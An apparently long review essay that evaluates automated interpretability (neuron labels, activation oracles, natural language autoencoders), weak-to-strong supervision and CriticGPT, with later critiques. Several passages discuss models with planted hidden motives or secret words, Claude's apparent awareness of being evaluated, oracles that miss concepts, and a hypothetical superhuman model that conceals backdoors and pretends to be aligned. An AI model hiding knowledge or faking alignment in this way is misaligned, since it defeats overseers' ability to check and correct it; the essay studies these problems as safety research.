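Their first test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and searched a large body of text for sentences on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that the explanations covered (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (the recall). The toy example above is based on one of their cases, in which a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about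 Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with performance on the new test, so it did not separate good explanations from bad ones.

Huang and colleagues show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts will all contain "2000", and the explanation will fit them. The test reveals the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half a percent.

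The test is a little unfair to OpenAI because it counts any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and some of the missed firings were probably weak.

The second test, about cause and effect, is harder to explain away. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 should answer 2024. If one neuron stores the year, replacing its activation with the value it has when the prompt contains 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this type on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as changing neurons chosen at random. Neurons to do with numbers had more effect than random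 ones, but far less than neurons the researchers picked simply by checking which ones fired on the right words. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

So I would not call the 2023 result understanding of a model, even for the best-explained neurons.

On most of the tasks, using these labels to choose which GPT-2 neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

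Many of the explanations were also vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, still offers a version of OpenAI's method, and in May 2025 its maintainer changed the instructions to discourage phrases like "related to".

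### Better units, same kind of label

Researchers next moved from labelling neurons to labelling the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, but someone still has to work out which one. Because there can be millions of features, researchers returned to OpenAI's idea of having a language model write the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a framework for doing this across several models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team combined automated explanations with sparse autoencoders in its Transformer Debugger.

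Automated labelling had become an ordinary research tool, a real achievement for the 2023 experiment, but doubts about its scores remained. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as a trained network's, a good score doesn't show that anyone has understood what the trained network learned.

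Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a project that came closer to research. In it, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, studies the neurons of vision models. It generates or edits pictures, sees how the neuron reacts, and uses the result to plan its next experiment. For artificial neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people. This supports a small part of claim 3, because the AI chose its own experiments, though people had posed the question and built the tools.

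### Putting questions to a model's activations

By 2025 some researchers had given up on labelling parts one at a time. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to take in the original's activations (here the whole list of numbers at one layer) and answer questions about them in plain English. They used about a million training examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks that involved guessing the neighbouring text.

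Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models with secrets. One set of models played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a word they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test the lead was narrower, at 59% to 52%. In a third test, on models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, an auditing agent using the oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice without detecting that anything was wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it answers even when it has little information.

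It is also hard to tell whether such a system's descriptions draw on the model's activations or just its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) by giving a model the original text from an earlier benchmark, without any activations. With Llama 3, this matched the best activation-reading method at 64%, and with Ministral it did better, 68% to 61%. They also found that the descriptions often reflected information in the describing model rather than in the model under study.

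Karvonen and colleagues had designed their tests with this objection in mind. In one, they trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle identified details such as her favourite food about 14% of the time for open models, up from 5% without that training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The sentence contained none of these details, so the oracle was extracting some information from the activations, though not much. Oracles can also miss information without any sign that they have done so. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

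### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who both co-wrote the neuron paper, also co-wrote a May 2026 Anthropic paper built around a similar idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As in 2023, a description is good if a model can recover the numbers from it, but the newer method also uses the score to train the explainer. A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

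The best evidence that this is useful comes from a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed a strong focus on the user being a native Russian speaker, well before the model replied. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Here AI-written explanations helped people diagnose a problem in a frontier model, though it was a data error rather than a hidden goal. Nobody had managed such a diagnosis with the GPT-2 labels.

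The descriptions also contain many false statements about the model's input text, and further training did not reduce them. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the text, but they can't check statements about what the model believes that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across tokens and check them by other methods.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It says that explanations can be wrong, but it is bolder than the paper about whether Claude knows when someone is testing it. According to the announcement, the method indicates that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The paper counts a problem toward this figure if at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description mentioning an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente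 and colleagues call that rule arbitrary and advise using the figures only for comparisons. The announcement's main example is a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, but it leaves out that the method detected less awareness on this test than Claude had openly expressed.

The comparisons are fairly convincing. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use, tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and moved in the expected direction when they altered the model's internal sense of being tested. This supports only a modest version of claim 2, because nobody can directly check what Claude believes. The right answer was known for a model with a planted motive. Without access to the training data, an auditing agent found that motive 12–15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

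## December 2023: Weak models supervise stronger ones

In the neuron experiment, OpenAI used its most capable model to study a much weaker one. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed two months later, was preparing for the reverse, in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. No such systems existed to experiment on, so the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), used a small language model in place of people to supervise a large one that represented superhuman AI.

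If people train a future model to report whether code is safe, they will mislabel code whose dangers are too subtle for them to notice, like the missed bugs in Leike's example. The model might learn to repeat their mistakes, or it might learn what they were trying to label and apply its better knowledge to the code they misjudged. Burns and colleagues call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization. They thought it was possible because the supervisor doesn't have to teach the model anything new. A model that can write complicated code should already be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge.

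AI supplies labels in this experiment and does no research. The small model stands in for a fallible human supervisor and isn't proposed as a supervisor for future systems. People devised and compared the training methods, and Anthropic didn't hand that search to AI agents until April 2026. The experiment therefore bears mainly on claim 2, which concerns answers that people cannot check, and not on claim 3, that AI can do alignment research. It is still connected to automated research because OpenAI hoped to use the technique to align the first model capable of such research. Burns and colleagues expected that model to surpass people in important ways, so ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough to align it.

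### From three accuracies to one ratio

In one task, a model reads a science question and a proposed answer, then decides whether the answer is correct. The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers split the labelled questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the second half, making some mistakes. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these labels.
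3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, the PGR is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or about 0.67. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct labels. The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so accuracies of 60%, 62% and 63% also give 0.67, even though the student gained only two percentage points.

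The models were pretrained relatives of GPT-4, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. They did not include the real GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so OpenAI calls the supervisor "GPT-2-level". Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of that work, so the headline result for GPT-4 is close to a proper held-out test.

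### Good results on benchmarks, poor ones on preferences

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 standard benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to name the best first move in a puzzle. The last task, which used OpenAI's private training data for ChatGPT's reward models, was to predict which of two responses a person had preferred.

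With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. How far they beat them depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
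| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. This is surprising because the training rewarded GPT-4 only for agreeing with its supervisor.

The preference task matters most for alignment, since RLHF uses reward models to train chatbots, and it had the worst results. The test was also easier than real use would be. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted preferences, but did not train a chatbot against its scores. Because of Goodhart's law, a reward model can be fairly accurate on a fixed set of responses and still be a bad guide in that training. They listed such training as a test for later work.

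Beating the supervisor is also a low bar if the large model could have done the task unaided. At a preview talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an audience member asked Collin Burns whether the large model wouldn't do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting a model without fine-tuning was competitive for the very largest models, but definitely not for smaller ones. The chess results support the questioner's concern, since large models supervised by much weaker ones sometimes chose worse moves than the same models without fine-tuning. The method did better on language tasks. In a comparison on seven benchmarks, fine-tuning on weak labels generally beat putting weakly labelled examples into the prompt, provided the researchers also used their best training method.

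### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

That method is the auxiliary confidence loss. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's prediction toward the supervisor's, mistakes included. The confidence loss pulls it toward a mixture of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

The verdict is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is its weight in the training target. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 40% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning would train the student toward 0.4. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which is close to the student's original prediction.

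On the language benchmarks, this helped a lot when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was only a little larger than the supervisor, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preferences.

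The method also uses information that may not be available in practice. The researchers set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes". This was reasonable because they had balanced the benchmarks that way. Someone using the method to look for dangerous code would not know how much of it was dangerous and would have to estimate the proportion from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing usually had little effect, though it helped significantly in a few settings.

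For chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the final student, with two intermediate models in all. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy had levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. This experiment is the closest in the paper to OpenAI's idea that each model could help align the next, the subject of claim 4, although the models in the chain pass on only chess moves. In early tests, bootstrapping produced small gains on the language tasks and none on the preferences, and Burns and colleagues concluded that in its simple form it "will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors".

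A different method, unsupervised fine-tuning, improved results on the preference data. Before the student sees any weak labels, it practises predicting the text of the conversations, including both good and bad responses, without being told which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the task more prominent in the model's internal representations. It raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra practice. They reached 30–40% only by also stopping training when the student scored best against the correct labels. They call this "cheating", since nobody would have those labels in real use. They also note that some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the practice text may itself have helped the student.

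The paper reports unsupervised fine-tuning results only for the preference data, where neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping had helped. It says that none of its methods works in every setting, and describes them as proofs of concept rather than something to deploy.

### "Most of GPT-4's capabilities"

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that announced the paper, opens with the bigger claim that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities", with a result "close to GPT-3.5-level performance". The paper's abstract makes nearly the same comparison with GPT-3.5 but adds "on NLP tasks", meaning the language benchmarks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the paper, repeated the post's unqualified version in *Weak-to-strong generalization* on the personal website For Our Posterity.

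"Most" refers to the PGR of nearly 80%, which is a share of the gap in accuracy on yes-or-no questions. In the talk, Burns gave the example of a supervisor with about 60% accuracy whose student reached just over 80%, on questions where guessing gets 50%. This is a real gain, but the experiment did not measure whether weak supervision elicits GPT-4's other abilities, such as writing programs and essays. In tests other than benchmark questions, the researchers did not recover most of GPT-4's ability with a supervisor that weak.

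The post adds that the student generalizes "correctly even to hard problems where the small model failed". That is true of many benchmark questions, but a side experiment on chess gives a reason for caution. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with the correct answers, so there were no supervisor's mistakes to copy. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

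The post qualifies its opening claim further down. It limits the result to language tasks, puts the student's performance "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5", changes "most" to "much", and reports that the method fails on ChatGPT preference data. Anyone who read to the end would have had a fair picture, but people quote the opening, which turns a result about one kind of test into a statement about the whole model.

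The paper's other main finding is a warning about OpenAI's own methods. If a student trained on weak preference labels recovers only a tenth of the gap, then training superhuman models with ordinary human feedback may get much less from them than they are capable of. The 2023 paper's introduction says that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, while its abstract says "may" and the post says "could". In the version for a 2024 machine learning conference, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the introduction also says "may". The softer wording is probably right for an experiment with stand-ins, but the warning is at least as well supported as the good news. It comes from the data OpenAI actually uses, and it is strengthened by the experiment's main weaknesses, because they make weak supervision look better than it is.

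### The talk, the grants and the press

Burns's talk, given in the week of the release, was closer in its claims to the paper than to the top of the post. Burns called the benchmarks "a very simple setting" and said that nobody yet knew how to get good results for the full RLHF process. As a milestone, Burns hoped to align GPT-4 as well as OpenAI already had, with GPT-2 as the only supervisor and no people involved. Burns said that even this would not solve alignment.

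Much of the talk was an appeal for other researchers to join in. Burns argued that the work needed little computing power, resembled ordinary machine learning research and had plenty of "low hanging fruit". OpenAI released its code and, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants. Laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could get up to $2 million, and graduate students could get one-year fellowships of $150,000. Burns had also promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper, but OpenAI later moved that money into the grants programme.

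The press was fairly restrained about the results but often confused about the experiment. MIT Technology Review called the results "mixed", in an article that AIPressRoom reposted as *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* repeated the magazine's judgement that the paper "heralds no big breakthrough". But the magazine also reported that GPT-4 trained by GPT-2 did "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" on the language tasks. These are almost certainly PGR figures, because a student 70% better than a supervisor that is right 60% of the time would be right 102% of the time, which is impossible.

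Other outlets mistook the small model, which stood in for human supervisors, for part of OpenAI's proposed solution. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) said OpenAI was suggesting that a less advanced neural network could automate supervision by keeping an advanced one from producing harmful output. Gizmodo likewise described small AI models that teach as "the proposed solution". BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* went further and wrongly treated the experiment as a trial of the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI had promised in July, although the GPT-2-level model only answered benchmark questions and chose chess moves. Readers could easily make this mistake if they missed that OpenAI's question, "can small models supervise large models?", was an analogy.

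### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues named two important ways their experiment differs from the problem it represents, and both probably make the results too optimistic.

Future models may copy their supervisors' mistakes much more easily than the models in these experiments did. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a superhuman model would be very good at predicting what a person would say about a piece of code. Training it on human labels might then teach it to give the answer a person would give. GPT-4's pretraining gave it no comparable practice at predicting what a GPT-2-level model would say. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. That may only be because small models' mistakes are hard for large models to predict, so the result may be less encouraging than it looks.

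To test how much the kind of mistake matters, the researchers created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistake. When the mistakes were random, the student could average them out and do far better than its labels. When the labels were wrong on all the longest questions, the student quickly learned the pattern. People's mistakes often follow patterns too. The workers who labelled Anthropic's early data, for example, tended to reward evasive answers.

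Burns and colleagues then made it trivial for the student to copy its supervisor by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though a few tasks still showed a real gain. They describe this as an extreme version of the problem, but a model that could predict people's opinions almost perfectly would be in much the same position as these students, even without the opinions written into the question.

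This is the most important evidence against extrapolating from the main result, and it is in an appendix. OpenAI's post says that future models may copy human mistakes more easily and that this "could make generalization harder", but it doesn't mention that the researchers had tested this and seen the effect almost vanish. An experiment with people as the supervisors would help settle how serious the problem is. The paper suggests having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, and the conference version suggests using adults who label questions outside their expertise.

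### Answers already in the training data

The other difference is that GPT-4's training data probably included people's answers to many of the questions. Simple science questions like those in the benchmark are common on the internet, and so are human judgements about ethics and sentiment. The weak labels may have worked by bringing out what GPT-4 had learned from human writing. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would be things that no person has written down, and it could be harder to bring out.

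The researchers have a partial reply to this objection. In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for two newer models that had learned from images alone, without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the pictures. The stronger of the two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The other student's PGR was 0.58. This answers the worry about training data, because it shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model did not get from human answers. But people are still good at sorting photographs into familiar categories, and the experiment does not address the worry about imitation, because it gave the students no special ability to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

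Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher at the University of Stuttgart, raised a different doubt about the analogy in the article that AIPressRoom reposted. He thought GPT-2 might be "too dumb to be a good teacher", since it tends to produce nonsense on anything complex, and wanted to know what would happen with GPT-3. The researchers partly answered this by testing supervisors of many sizes. Better supervisors led to a higher PGR on the language benchmarks and in chess. OpenAI's plan also assumes a smaller gap than the widest one in the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the first automated researchers might be at most 10,000 times ahead of their supervisors in effective computing power. But on the preference data, the task closest to real alignment training, even narrow gaps gave poor results, so a better teacher would not have solved the problem there.

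### A model that withholds the answer

Hagendorff's second, more serious objection is that the method doesn't deal with a superintelligence that, in the article's words, "hides its true behavior and pretends to be aligned when it isn't".

Suppose a model can recognise every backdoor in a program, while its human supervisors can spot only the clumsy ones. The supervisors will label programs with subtle backdoors as safe. A model that generalizes as they intend will still flag those programs. But a model that deliberately conceals the subtle backdoors will call the programs safe, which matches the labels exactly, so plain fine-tuning won't correct it. The confidence loss doesn't help either, because it reinforces the answer the model gives, even when the model can recognise that the program has a backdoor.

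The experiment could not reveal this problem. Its students were pretrained models that had learned only to predict text, and nothing suggests that they had a reason to hide what they knew about science questions or chess. The ceiling has the same limitation, because it measures the large model's full knowledge only if the model performs as well as it can when trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered it by openly assuming that pretrained models will be "highly intelligent but not highly agentic", with no long-term goals and so nothing to hide. They plan to bring out such a model's abilities first, then use them to build an aligned system that can act on its own. They don't claim that the assumption is true, and they call for work to test it. The assumption is plausible for the models they used, but a developer would need to know whether it will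 hold for a superhuman model, and high benchmark accuracy provides no information about that.

In the experiment, the researchers know the right answers. An audience member at Burns's talk asked how anyone could tell whether the model had generalized as intended when people provide the labels. Burns said that the full answer was mostly future work. One idea was to check whether several very different ways of generalizing all fit the labels, and to distrust the result if they do. The paper also proposes checking a model's answers to related questions for consistency.

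These checks are sensible but limited. In the backdoor example, both the honest and the dishonest answers fit the labels, so the first check would correctly show that the developer should not trust the model, but it would not show which answers were true. A capable liar could also give consistent answers, as could a model that had learned to imitate a consistent person.

### Later theory and tests

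Theorists have since tried to work out when weak supervision should succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks. It concludes that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalize well, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. The student should not train for too long, or it will start to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

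The second condition matches what OpenAI had seen. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell before training had gone through the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But finding that peak required the correct labels, and stopping when the student agreed best with the weak labels recovered only a third of that improvement.

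The same theoretical work includes a more hopeful result for tasks in which the model predicts a quantity. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. The result is attractive because a developer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers. However, the assumptions must rule out a student that disagrees because it is mistaken or dishonest, and they are hard to verify without correct answers.

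In the hardest recent test, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied closely related methods for getting true answers from a model when people can't supply labels for the task. Some of these methods train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. Others use no labels and look for answers that are confident and consistent. One of these, which Burns helped develop before the OpenAI paper, looks in the model's activations for a direction that gives opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question.

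The researchers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and a related one. They applied these methods to Llama 3.1, an open model, under three conditions they expect in real use.

- **Something other than truth stands out.** On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the statements by whether they leaned left or right, although the prompt asked whether they were true. On a set of online comments, they picked up toxicity when the prompt asked about something else.
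- **One kind of answer is rare.** The methods had to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The label-free methods did poorly even when the training data contained equal numbers of each, partly because they responded to features such as length. They often did worse when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, which is closer to what a developer looking for rare sabotage would have.
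- **Some questions have no answer the model could know.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, on which a good method should be unsure. Many methods were as confident about the opinions as about the maths, or more so. One of them ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

The researchers also tried combining several methods, and training on labelled easy questions together with unlabelled hard ones. These approaches sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably in all three conditions.

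Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, so their study is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's method. However, they note that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they tested. This overlap is concerning because a student that trains partly on its own verdicts could reinforce a wrong idea of the task, as one of the techniques did with the political opinions. OpenAI's half-and-half cutoff would also be a poor guess if dangers were rare. Some of the datasets were artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics, which a method could separate by subject. The study also did not include models that deliberately interfere with the methods, so it does not test Hagendorff's objection either.

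Canavan and colleagues point out that people would use weak-to-strong methods where they have no correct answers, for example to detect an AI breaking the law in ways they would not notice. If the method has learned to recognise the wrong thing, its output may not reveal the mistake, and the developer may find out only after serious harm. They therefore recommend testing these methods on data that contains the difficulties they would face in real use, because good scores on standard maths and preference benchmarks would probably make the methods look safer than they are.

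## 2024: AI critics and solutions written to be checkable

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to perform well even though people mislabel some of its training examples. In 2024, OpenAI also published two ways to help people make fewer mistakes. One is a critic model that points out bugs to the person reviewing a program. The other is a training game that teaches a model to write solutions people can check quickly. The Superalignment team did the research for both, but the papers appeared in June and July, after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

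Both approaches rely on a modified form of the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If people can no longer judge a model's work directly, they may still be able to judge a criticism of it, or a version the model wrote to be easy to check.

### Critiques of summaries

The critic developed from an experiment on summaries that OpenAI had cited in its first alignment plan. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Labellers then looked for flaws, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques.

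The main finding was that assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. To check that they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers asked some writers to plant a subtle flaw in a summary and write down what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The same writers judged 71% of the other criticisms valid when the labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though assisted labellers also found more of the serious ones.

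Saunders and colleagues also made OpenAI's early measurements of the discriminator-critique gap. They had a model write two summaries and choose the better one, using either its own verdict on whether each was flawed or critiques whose seriousness a person judged. Choosing by verdict led to better summaries than choosing by critique.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". The accompanying paper presents this conclusion with less confidence. On artificial tasks, the gap between detecting flaws and articulating them appeared for logic puzzles but was reversed for addition and reading comprehension. Even on summaries, the models' judgements may have relied on clues other than flaws. For example, a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person tends to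 make mistakes.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Summaries are easy to evaluate, and the labellers needed only about ten minutes for each. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code instead, partly because the alignment research assistant that OpenAI hoped to build would write a lot of code, and partly because code is "crisp", meaning it has a fairly clear test of success. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family. They trained it in three steps, then used a search procedure to improve its critiques.

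1. A contractor takes a short program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the altered program alongside their own description of the bug. They also rate whether each critique mentions the bug, invents problems or complains about trivia.
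3. The researchers train a reward model on these rankings and use it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.
4. When the critic reviews a new program, the search repeatedly makes it quote another piece of the code and comment on it. The search keeps the most promising drafts at each stage and ends up with 28 candidates.

The search picks the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of comments

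Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and makes two comments, while another scores 0.7 and makes four. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so it picks the longer one. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented problems, so a developer can set the bonus according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

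In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function tested whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly warned that files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would pass the test. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which is not really a fault.

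The method needed planted bugs as ground truth for training as well as for scoring. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the critiques were of ordinary code that had earned a low rating. They agreed much more when they had a description of a particular bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

### Critics, contractors and teams

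McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two kinds of bug. Contractors had planted some, as in training. The others were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed during ordinary labelling.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time when the code contained planted bugs. The preference was weaker for bugs that ChatGPT had made in its own code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

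| Critiques of ChatGPT's own bugs | Contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT vs contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT vs ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The human reviewers were reasonably well qualified, reporting a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on a typical review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to how short the reviews were, and also to unfamiliar libraries and difficult bugs. They think some people could surely do better than the critic.

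Part of the critic's advantage on planted bugs probably comes from its training on similar ones. The researchers found that reinforcement learning had trained it not to report many types of error that contractors rarely planted, which is a weakness in a tool meant to find mistakes nobody has thought of.

In the team condition, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques also included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted contractors.

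The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests comparing an assisted reviewer with one who accepts everything the AI reports. The contractors did better than such a reviewer by removing false alarms, but they didn't help find more bugs. This filtering works only while they can recognise a false claim about the code.

CriticGPT was also somewhat useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. Contractors who read its critiques agreed that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers, and people who have just read a critique may be more inclined to agree with it. Still, the critic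 exposed hundreds of errors that the original contractors had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also returned to the question of what information a model has but leaves out of its output. They trained models to classify whether a contractor had tampered with a program, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. In those cases, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no verdict is therefore a poor measure of all the information it has, and a critic that matches those verdicts could still omit some of it.

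### "Outperform those without help 60% of the time"

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced CriticGPT, reports in its opening paragraph that people with the critic's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The post later explains that this figure, 60.4% in the table, is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, so 50% would mean no preference. It doesn't measure how often assisted reviewers were right about whether a program worked.

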